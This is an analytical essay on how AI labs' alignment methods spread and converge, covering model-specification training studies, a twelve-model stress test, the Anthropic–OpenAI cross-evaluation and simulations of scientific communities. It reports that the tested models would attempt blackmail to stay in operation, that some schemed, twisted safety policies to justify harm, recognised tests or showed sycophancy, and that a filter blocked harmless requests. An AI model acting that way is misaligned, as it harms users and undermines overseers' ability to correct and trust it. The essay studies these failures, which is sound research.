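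The remaining disagreement is over whether a developer should give a model more rules or better reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this on two of Alibaba's open Qwen models. They wrote a specification with five rules and made two longer versions of it. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other, equally long, broke each rule into many subrules. They trained models on documents about each version and then on examples of good behavior.

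Both longer versions made the models behave better in the blackmail-style tests. Reasons worked better than subrules at preventing one failure, in which a model twists its own safety policy to justify harm. With the bare rules, the older Qwen model did this 20% of the time. Subrules cut that to 12% and reasons to 2%. On the newer model, the rate was 6% with bare rules, 2% with subrules and zero with reasons.

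The same study compared document training with an imitation of OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment. Without either kind of training, the older model misbehaved in 68% of tests. Fine-tuning it on reasoning examples, as in deliberative alignment, reduced this to 48%, while training it on documents and then fine-tuning it reduced this to 5%. But the imitation left out OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage, and on the newer model it matched the combined method when given far more fine-tuning data. The researchers also belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship. Their results give some support to Anthropic's preference for explanations, and also suggest that a sufficiently detailed rulebook can achieve much of the same improvement.

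### The stress test of twelve models

The finished models behave differently, whatever the similarities in their training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The lead researcher was an Anthropic fellow, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines also took part.

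Researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation. They took 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profit. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user already leaned heavily to one side, which makes a neutral answer harder.

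For each request, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favors it. An AI model then placed all twelve answers on the scale. The disagreement on a request is the larger of two standard deviations:

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

Zhang and colleagues treated a standard deviation of 1.5 as high disagreement. A standard deviation that large requires two scores at least 3 points apart, the distance from strong support to neutrality.

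At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 of more than 300,000 requests, and the models diverged much more strongly on over 70,000. Models from the same company also diverged. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 20,790 requests that split the Claude models and 26,295 that split OpenAI's. One cause was a separate filter for dangerous biology, unrelated to either model's values, that Anthropic had added to Claude Opus 4. The filter blocked harmless requests that Claude Sonnet 4 answered, such as one for a synthetic biology study plan.

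Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, OpenAI models on efficiency, and Gemini models on emotional depth. Claude models were up to seven times as likely as others to decline a questionable request, though they usually explained why and offered an alternative. OpenAI's o3 refused outright most often. Models from the same company were less consistent on other values, such as social equity. All the models became more cautious when a request involved child grooming.

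The researchers designed the requests to make values conflict, so disagreement on 73% of them doesn't mean that two chatbots will disagree on 73% of ordinary questions. In the accompanying blog post, Zhang and colleagues add that their list of values came from Claude's conversations and that they mainly used Claude models as judges, both of which could bias the comparison. They also can't tell how much of the difference comes from written specifications and how much from pretraining data or other parts of training.

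### Barak's case that the models are alike

Boaz Barak works on alignment at OpenAI and co-wrote the research on deliberative alignment. After reading Claude's constitution, he suspected that Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents differ more than their training does, partly because each company chooses what to make public. He had earlier asked ChatGPT and Claude questions for a lecture, and their answers were more similar than different. One exception was that ChatGPT was willing to make fun of a short, balding computer science professor.

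He gave two reasons in the discussion that followed. The first was that useful techniques become widely known, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all encourage staff to publish safety work. The second was that companies under similar market pressures will want similar behavior from their models.

Barak still disagrees with Anthropic about what Claude's constitution should contain. He thinks it relies too much on personality and treats rules as a temporary crutch. In his view, the main advantage of rules is that people can debate them, agree on them, and then expect everyone to comply, including those who lost the argument. He was surprised by how much freedom the constitution would give Claude to follow a universal ethics if Claude ever discovered one. But he was glad the companies were not doing exactly the same thing.

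Several readers on LessWrong objected. One thought tests of current models were poor evidence that there was little difference. The same reader pointed out that the constitution deals at length with people using AI to seize power, while it was unclear what an OpenAI model should do in that situation. Another argued that Anthropic had at least planned for a model that develops its own values, whereas OpenAI had mostly left this to chance. A third reader thought editing the rules would stop working as a safeguard once humans lost control.

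Another reader concluded from Barak's post that all leading models will grow more alike as they improve. Barak replied that he had not meant to claim anything about every company or the distant future.

A few questions in a lecture are much weaker evidence than 300,000 test requests, but the two findings are compatible. Models can give similar answers to most of what people ask and different answers to requests written to bring out their differences. The objections are about rare, high-stakes situations, and Barak could not have learned much about those from his questions.

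### The companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some outside safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret from a user | Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly |
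| Obeying the developer when a user objects | Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Claude declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more up |
| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |

OpenAI cautions against reading these results as a ranking. Its testers had found the prompts for the second test by attacking OpenAI's own models, so Claude may have had weaknesses that nobody looked for. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks, but in one jailbreak test, Claude did better with its reasoning switched off.

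An unofficial summary of Anthropic's half, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes o3 as better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with simulated crimes, including drug synthesis and bioweapons, much more readily than Claude did. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the results, and its test software probably put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

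Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not fall into two groups, though one might expect them to if the companies had really distinct approaches to alignment. On misuse, OpenAI's o3 resembled Claude Sonnet 4 more than it resembled GPT-4.1, which also came from OpenAI and was supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Every model tested showed some sycophancy, and every one would attempt blackmail to stay in operation in scenarios that gave it a strong enough motive and a clear opportunity.

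### What the newer labs have disclosed

There is too little information to say whether OpenAI's other offshoots have a different approach. When Zhang and colleagues stress-tested models in 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec was the only detailed public specification they found, so xAI had not published a comparable one. Grok 4 gave the most answers that differed from those of nearly all the other models, often because it complied with requests they refused, such as writing dark comedy about suicide. This doesn't show that xAI trains Grok differently, because the same kind of training can produce a more permissive model if the judges that rate its answers are given different instructions.

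Schulman's part in the stress test shows that someone senior at Thinking Machines takes specifications seriously, but not how the company would align its own model. Safe Superintelligence is even more secretive. Outsiders can't tell whether either company is working on something original.

### Why different answers do not show independent failure

Two models can hold different values and still depend on the same assumptions. In a small example, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about different invented specifications. One specification explained a preference for cream cheese over Brie as a liking for affordable things, and the other as a liking for American things. They then gave both copies identical training on cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

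The two models acquired their values through the same procedure, though their answers alone would suggest they had little in common. If that procedure taught models to recite values without acting on them, it would have failed in both models despite their different opinions.

The stress test contains better evidence, from real products. Three AI judges checked whether five OpenAI models had complied with the Model Spec on 1,000 randomly chosen requests. The judges found a problem with at least one model's answer on 23.9% of the requests, and with all five on 1.1%. No single model can have failed on more than 23.9%. Even if each had failed that often, independent failures would have coincided on only

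0.239⁵ ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08% of requests

The observed rate was about 14 times as high. Joint failures were also more common where the five models disagreed most, occurring on 9.7% of high-disagreement requests and 0.7% of low-disagreement ones. The models gave varied answers, and the judges objected to all of them.

Zhang and colleagues trace many of these cases to contradictions in the Model Spec. When a user requests risky information with a possible research use, for example, a model must break either the principle of assuming good intentions or the safety rules. The judges agreed only moderately (κ = 0.42), and Claude flagged more answers than the other two. Some of the joint failures may therefore come from unclear wording more than from bad behavior. The failures also all occurred in one company's models, and Claude, which has a different document, would not necessarily fail in the same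 cases.

Because the two companies train their models on different documents, their failures are somewhat independent. If Claude's judgment turns out to be poor, a model that sticks to OpenAI's rules might avoid its mistakes. If no rule covers a situation, or the danger comes from the people giving orders, a model with values of its own might do better. Having two documents is useful in these cases because the fault lies in what one of them asks for.

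The documents offer much less protection against failures in how the models learn. Both companies rely on being able to train a written specification into a model, and on AI judges to recognize when the model has followed it. Anthropic has already seen a judge fail, when Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from Claude's preference training to pick out good examples for the blackmail problem. It did worse than a model prompted to remove the bad ones. They think the reward model was no better than Claude at judging how an agent should behave in that situation. A rival's reward model, trained mostly on chat, could easily have had the same weakness.

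Both companies also start from models trained on the same kinds of human writing. If stories about rogue AI partly explain why Claude resorted to blackmail, they may also partly explain why OpenAI's models did, though nobody has shown this. Anthropic responded by writing better stories for Claude, while OpenAI has emphasized reasoning about rules. Both companies test whether their remedies worked, but a capable model may recognize the tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

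Now that both documents are public, researchers could measure some of this directly by giving Claude and OpenAI's models the same difficult tasks and having people judge each model by its own company's document. They could then compare how often both models fail on the same task with how often that would happen if their failures were independent. This would give the first rough estimate of the correlation r for two real alignment methods, at least for failures that the judges can see.

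## Do shared assumptions spread faster than independent approaches form?

Anthropic and OpenAI now train their models on written documents in similar ways, but nobody has shown that an employee carried the technique from one to the other. In some of the other cases, a person clearly did carry something. The table compares all nine cases. The speeds are rough because most are measured between public dates, and labs often use a method before they announce it.

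| Case | What traveled | Main route | How fast | Evidence that people carried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral groups | Training algorithms | John Schulman, then papers | About two years | Good for the algorithms, weak for beliefs about risk |
| Lab foundings | Confidence in larger models; preference training | Founders and papers | About a year for preference training | Good for the confidence, weak for preference training |
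| Fellowships | Mentors' research priorities | Supervision and references | 3 to 15 months | Moderate: alumni describe it, but no study has a comparison group |
| Forums | Arguments and background assumptions | Public posts | Hours | None, and nobody needs to move |
| Meta's hiring campaign | Know-how about training | Job offers | Weeks | Plausible for know-how, weak for alignment |
| California's non-compete ban | Skills and opinions | Job changes | Days | Good that people move more, none about which ideas they bring |
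| DeepMind's publication limits | Unpublished methods | Job changes | Unknown | Weak: lab employees' impressions |
| Interpretability | The aim of explaining networks fully; sparse autoencoders | Neel Nanda for the aim, papers for the tool | Months for the tool | Fairly good for the aim, weak for the tool |
| The Anthropic–OpenAI split | Training on the text of a written document | Probably papers | About 11 months | None |

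Published methods spread whether or not anyone changes jobs. When a new hire clearly made a difference, they brought an aim or a skill that the lab often already wanted. Jan Leike said he would continue his OpenAI team's mission at Anthropic, which had already been working on part of it for two years. Hiring seems to strengthen existing agreement between labs more often than it creates new agreement.

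The evidence is mixed on whether close ties reduce variety. Anthropic's founders kept most of OpenAI's technical assumptions, but David Silver left DeepMind to build a system that learns nothing from human writing. MATS favors applicants who rank AI risks in the expected order, yet some of its alumni founded Timaeus, which has a research agenda that no lab had. Ties between labs can also spread doubt. DeepMind and Anthropic stopped trying to fully explain neural networks within about a year of each other, after reading each other's work.

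Accounts of how fast ideas spread between labs also conflict. Lab employees say secrets leak almost at once, while DeepMind's managers think a six-month embargo is worthwhile. Both could be right if general ideas leak in days but the details that make them work take longer.

### Adoption against invention

A simple model of how innovations spread gives a sense of the time scales. Let x be the share of labs that use a method, and suppose that labs adopt it because others have. Then

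dx/dt = βx(1 − x)

where β measures how strongly the labs that use the method influence the rest. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few labs are left to convert. The solution is

ln(x / (1 − x)) = βt + constant

Going from 10% to 90% raises the left side from −ln 9 to ln 9, so it takes 2·ln 9/β years. That is about 2.9 years if β = 1.5 and 5.9 years if β = 0.75. Both values are assumptions, since nobody has measured β for alignment methods, and there are too few frontier labs to fit a smooth curve.

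The dates in the nine cases give a rough idea of how long a new approach needs before a leading lab uses it.

| Approach | First public statement | Use in a leading lab's model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training with neural networks | 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | About 5 years |
| Interpretability of language models at Anthropic | 2021 | Safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | About 4 years |
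| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | None |
| Simplex's use of computational mechanics | 2024 | None announced | More than 2 years so far |

Deliberative alignment was quick because it refined methods OpenAI already used, and because the company announced the method only when it was ready. Preference training and interpretability started much further from a usable product. About five years passed between the first paper on preference training and InstructGPT, but Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all adopted the method less than two years later.

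Suppose a tenth of labs use a method when a researcher first proposes an alternative, and the alternative takes five years to develop. By then, the existing method would have reached 99.5% of labs if the rate of spread, β, is 1.5, and 83% if β is 0.75. Unless β is below 0.44, at least half of labs would be using the existing method by the time the alternative is ready.

The new approach can still be useful, since a lab can combine methods, as DeepMind's safety plan already does. But the standard method may use most of the staff and computing power, so that the alternative takes ten years instead of five or is never finished. The table also omits approaches that researchers abandoned before anyone noticed them, which makes invention look faster than it is. On the other hand, preference training only became useful once language models were good enough, so its five years may overstate the delay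 for an approach proposed today.

### Safety papers from outside the field

New approaches could come from researchers with no connection to the labs, and a count released in July 2026 suggests there are now many such researchers. For the count, an AI model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. The model classified 9 papers from 2019 as AI safety and 999 from 2026, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

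The compilers then searched the full texts for links to a list of known safety organizations, fellowships and funders, including the frontier labs. They found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers they could retrieve from 2026. They think they missed about a tenth of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 count to only about 167. Most of the growth in safety research therefore seems to come from people outside the small community that meets on the Alignment Forum and at MATS.

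But authors with no link to that community can still share its assumptions. For example, a student in a country with no safety organizations can learn preference training from a textbook and never ask whether preference judgments are a sound signal to train on. Of the 2,328 safety papers from all years, 48% were about interpretability (657) or alignment training (457). Most of this work assumes that studying a model's internals is useful or that training can make a model behave as intended. Only 27 papers dealt with agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent should reason and choose.

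Outside papers may also have little influence on the labs. A method that works on a small open model has to be tested again on a frontier model, and only someone at the lab can do that. It would help to know how often the labs' papers cite unconnected authors, but the count doesn't include citations.

A link to a safety organization doesn't prove that a paper's authors think alike, either. The conferences are also an incomplete record of what labs read. They accepted only nine papers on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned, because much of that research appears in reports and forum posts. So the 84% of papers with no known link show that more people are working on safety, but they are weak evidence that more independent approaches are forming.

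### How fast agreement can stop learning

Rapid agreement isn't obviously bad, because if a method works, every lab should adopt it soon. The case for slowing agreement comes from mathematical models of how groups learn.

One of the earliest is in March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. March, who taught at Stanford's business school, imagined a world with 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. Fifty employees start with random beliefs about the facts, and on some points no belief at all. Their organization has an official view, which starts blank. Two things then happen in each period:

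1. Wherever the official view differs from an employee's belief, the employee adopts the official view with probability p₁.
2. The official view moves toward the majority belief among employees who are right about more facts than it is.

The second step is faster when the better-informed employees agree with each other. If those who reject the official view on some point outnumber those who accept it by k, the view stays unchanged through the period with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ is how readily the organization learns. With p₂ = 0.5 and k = 3, that probability is 12.5%.

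Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs and learning stops, even if some of those beliefs are false. March ran each version of the model 80 times. The organization ended up knowing more when employees were slow to adopt the official view, because it could learn only from people who still disagreed with it. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a staff who all learned at the mixture's average speed. The slow learners supplied most of the new knowledge, which mostly benefited the fast learners.

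He then let employees leave at random and replaced them with recruits whose beliefs were random. Moderate turnover improved the official view if employees adopted it quickly. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their knowledge was less likely to duplicate what the organization already knew. If employees adopted the official view slowly, turnover only made it worse.

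March's last version is the closest to AI safety, where a new model can change which methods work. In this version, each fact had a 2% chance of flipping each period. Without turnover, the organization learned for a while, then stopped adjusting, and its knowledge decayed until it was no better than guessing. When each employee had a 10% chance of being replaced each period, the organization kept a moderate level of knowledge indefinitely.

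Movement between labs may help alignment research less than this might suggest. Recruits in March's model have random beliefs, and he warned that turnover would be much less useful if organizations hired people whose views were already close to the official one. A lab that hires from a rival with the same assumptions, or from a fellowship its own staff mentor, benefits less from turnover than one that hires from an unconnected field.

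David Lazer and Allan Friedman modeled a network of 100 problem-solvers in "The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation" (2007). Each person's solution consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on several of the others. Researchers call this an NK landscape, where N is the number of choices and K is how many others each one depends on. Because the choices interact, a solution can be better than every small variation on it and still be far from the best.

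In each round, people copied the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own. Otherwise they tried changing one choice. When everyone could see everyone else, the group improved quickly and then got stuck, because they had all copied the same fairly good solution. When people stood in a line and saw only their neighbors, good solutions spread slowly, but the group eventually found a better one.

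### Sharing bad luck

A group of researchers can settle on a view too early even without copying one another. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows that this can happen even when they share evidence and each weighs it correctly.

He gives the example of four medical researchers who think the chance that a new treatment beats the old one is 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two who favor the new treatment test it. It really is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which are 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. Each has a 40% chance of getting such a result, so both do 16% of the time. If all four hear both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 46%, so nobody tests the treatment again or discovers the mistake. If she had known only her own result, her estimate would have dropped only to about 56%, and she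 would have run another experiment.

Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten researchers choosing between methods. In the sparsest network, a ring, each researcher saw the results of two neighbors, while in the densest, each saw everyone's results. Over 10,000 runs of each, researchers in the ring were more likely to settle on the better method but took much longer. He found the same trade-off between speed and reliability when he tested every possible network of up to six researchers.

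The result depends on the assumption that only people who use a method produce evidence about it, which is broadly true of alignment. If Anthropic and DeepMind both stop trying to explain networks completely, any evidence that they gave up too soon will have to come from someone else, such as Nick Cammarata, who works on cleaner image models.

Labs often have less information than Zollman's researchers, because they can see what their rivals do but not all the evidence behind it. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains how this can cause an information cascade. People take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag, then announcing whether they think it holds more red or blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but has heard three people say red. The first of those three must have drawn at least two reds. With the fourth person's own marbles, that makes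 either three of each color or four reds and two blues, which is already enough reason to say red. The later announcements add only a little more evidence, and the fourth person says red too. The people who follow reason the same way, so nobody learns that the fourth person drew mostly blue.

In laboratory experiments, groups largely behave as the theory predicts and fail to use some of the information their members hold. Some people follow their own draw instead of the crowd, which helps everyone after them. In theory, a group will also escape a cascade eventually if someone can get evidence strong enough to outweigh all the announcements.

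Alignment methods could spread in the same way. A lab that sees three rivals use AI judges may reasonably conclude that all three tested them well, even if two had relied on the first lab's judgment. Publishing the tests along with the method would help, because other labs could then assess the evidence directly instead of inferring it from how many labs use the method.

### Where the effect disappears

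*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that sparse communication helps only in narrow conditions. In Zollman's original simulations, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. With six researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished when it succeeded about 53% of the time.

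The advantage was also smaller with more researchers or more data per researcher. In easy cases, almost every network found the right answer, and the ring took longer. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that scientists should not communicate less, because they usually can't tell whether they face a hard case, and there are better ways to improve their chances.

They do accept the broader finding, from Zollman's 2010 version of the model, that groups do better if members disagree for a while before they settle. Limited communication can sustain this disagreement, and so can researchers' strong prior opinions. Combining the two can backfire, since people who are both stubborn and poorly informed may never agree. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that whatever keeps scientists diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

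The usual historical example is also disputed. A large 1954 study found no bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 stomachs, and for decades most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause of ulcers. Bacteria turned out to be the main cause. Some philosophers think the mistake lasted because the study was so widely read. According to a later analysis of the medical literature, the episode doesn't show that too much communication does harm, and other examples may be hard to find.

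How well a network performs also depends on how people use their connections. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models people who can either copy a solution or work on one together. Sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, and dense networks did better when they mostly collaborated. A dense network in which people collaborated first and copied later got the benefits of both.

*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) tested real people in networks of 16 on a complex problem. Where a person's contacts were also in contact with each other, the group gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. The Alignment Forum's critics describe the field in a similar way, saying that people exchange a great deal of evidence and interpret it in much the same way.

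Alignment research probably includes both easy and hard cases. A lab can measure sycophancy thousands of times a day, so it will learn which of two treatments works better regardless of who talks to whom. Rare failures are harder to measure. If one method fails once in a million uses and another once in ten million, a lab would need millions of realistic tests to tell them apart. Few labs run such tests, and labs get little data about the failures they fear most. Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse communication helped under these conditions.

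These models also do not measure the danger of common-mode failure. In Zollman's simulations, a group succeeds when everyone adopts the better method. In alignment, even the better method may fail, and if every lab depends on it, they all fail together. The models support keeping alternatives until the evidence shows which method is better, but keeping some permanently would let another lab use a different method if the best one fails.

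A funder could preserve a variety of approaches by paying a few groups to work on an unpopular one for a fixed period, long enough to produce a fair test, while letting them read whatever they like. Making labs share less would be a poor way to preserve variety, because it would also slow the spread of warnings.

### AI advice and scientific variety

Researchers increasingly ask AI systems for ideas, which could make their approaches more alike even if they never speak to each other. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (August 2026), Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin tested this possibility in a simulation based on the NK landscape that Lazer and Friedman used.

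The model has 100 research teams, each with 20 choices to make. AI can advise on ten of them, such as how to analyze data, but not the others, such as how to run an animal study. In each round, a team has a 10% or 20% chance of looking at its contacts and copying the best performer, if that would be an improvement. Otherwise it asks the AI for advice or tries a change of its own, within a limited area of expertise. The simplest AI system advises every team to copy the most successful team's current choices on the ten it covers.

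The results depended on how separable the two halves of the problem were. For example, if the value of each choice depends on itself and nine others, and eight of those ten are in the same half, the problem is 80% separable. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and found that at 80% or more, moderate use of the AI improved the final results. At 70% or less, it made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. Teams with broad expertise often gained at first but ended up worse off than without AI.

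Uniform advice reduced the variety of the teams' choices by 25% on average. In separable problems this was often worthwhile, because the teams were agreeing on something better. In other problems, they copied choices that suited the leading team's circumstances but not their own, or wasted rounds asking for advice they couldn't use.

The researchers tried two remedies. An AI that picked at random from the top tenth of teams helped only with separable problems. An AI that recommended the best single change for each team, given the team's other choices, helped with a much wider range of problems and, when teams used it sparingly, preserved or slightly increased variety. But it had the exact result of every possible change, which no real adviser has. Simulated teams could also recognize bad advice immediately. A real lab might not discover a flaw in an alignment method until long after adopting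 it, so uniform advice could do more harm than it did in the simulation.

How well an alignment training method works seems to depend on what the model will do after release, its earlier training, and who or what judges its answers. For example, Anthropic's safety training worked in ordinary chat but failed to prevent blackmail when Claude had email and other tools. This dependence would make it risky to copy the leading lab's method without copying its circumstances, whether the recommendation comes from an AI system or a new employee.

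### Automated alignment research

AI agents can now do some alignment research as well as advise on it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, gives the best available evidence of how varied the agents' ideas are. For each of ten failures, such as sycophancy, AI agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five agents then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, with a shared forum and a leaderboard. Each proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and posted the result.

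The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, but those for a given failure were often much the same. For sycophancy, 98% had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, a form of preference training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. For two other failures, the agents began with a different method and switched to preference training when it scored higher.

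An AI judge that scored ideas individually for novelty rated the agents' winning methods slightly higher than experienced researchers' ideas, at 39 out of 100 against 36 for sycophancy and 42 against 41 for power seeking. But the agents' ideas are similar to each other because the agents all start from the same survey and model. A hundred such agents would add much less variety than a hundred people with different backgrounds, even if the people's ideas were slightly less original.

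Getting the agents to propose more novel methods was fairly easy. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that the judge rated as novel, the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a separate audit, in which an AI system held long conversations with the model to provoke bad behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The test covered only two failures, but it suggests that a lab could get more variety without giving up much performance.

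Cost is the main reason to think automation might help new approaches. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At that price, a lab could afford to test ideas that no employee would risk a year on. If agents cut the development time of an unfamiliar alternative from five years to one, then in the earlier adoption model with β = 0.75, a method that a tenth of labs used at the start would have reached only 19% of them by the time the alternative was ready.

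So far, agents have sped up the improvement of existing methods more than the creation of new ones. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on the ten failures to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. But Chen and colleagues kept the training method fixed and let Sonnet 5 create only the training data. A lab could use this approach to fix a known problem within days, and so could any rival that read the paper.

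Communication helped the agents, at least on tasks with a clear score. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the shared forum lowered the share of the possible improvement they achieved from 23% to 17%, and removing the literature survey lowered it from 29% to 21%. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not score higher. This is what we would expect from Rosenstock and colleagues' work, since the agents got a reliable result every half hour and could quickly drop a bad idea.

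Much of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways automated research could fail even if the agents are honest. It might find no way to align the next model, in which case the lab would at least know that it had no solution. Or it might produce a convincing solution with an error that neither people nor agents notice, and the lab would go ahead with false confidence.

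Agents at different labs could easily all make the second kind of mistake, because they learn from mostly the same literature. Using different companies' models would help somewhat, as it did when AI agents wrote separate versions of the same program. Labs could also start some agents from a different survey, or none, and require them to justify a method without citing the standard papers. Chen and colleagues' results suggest those agents would score lower at first, so a lab that judged them only by the leaderboard would probably shut them down.
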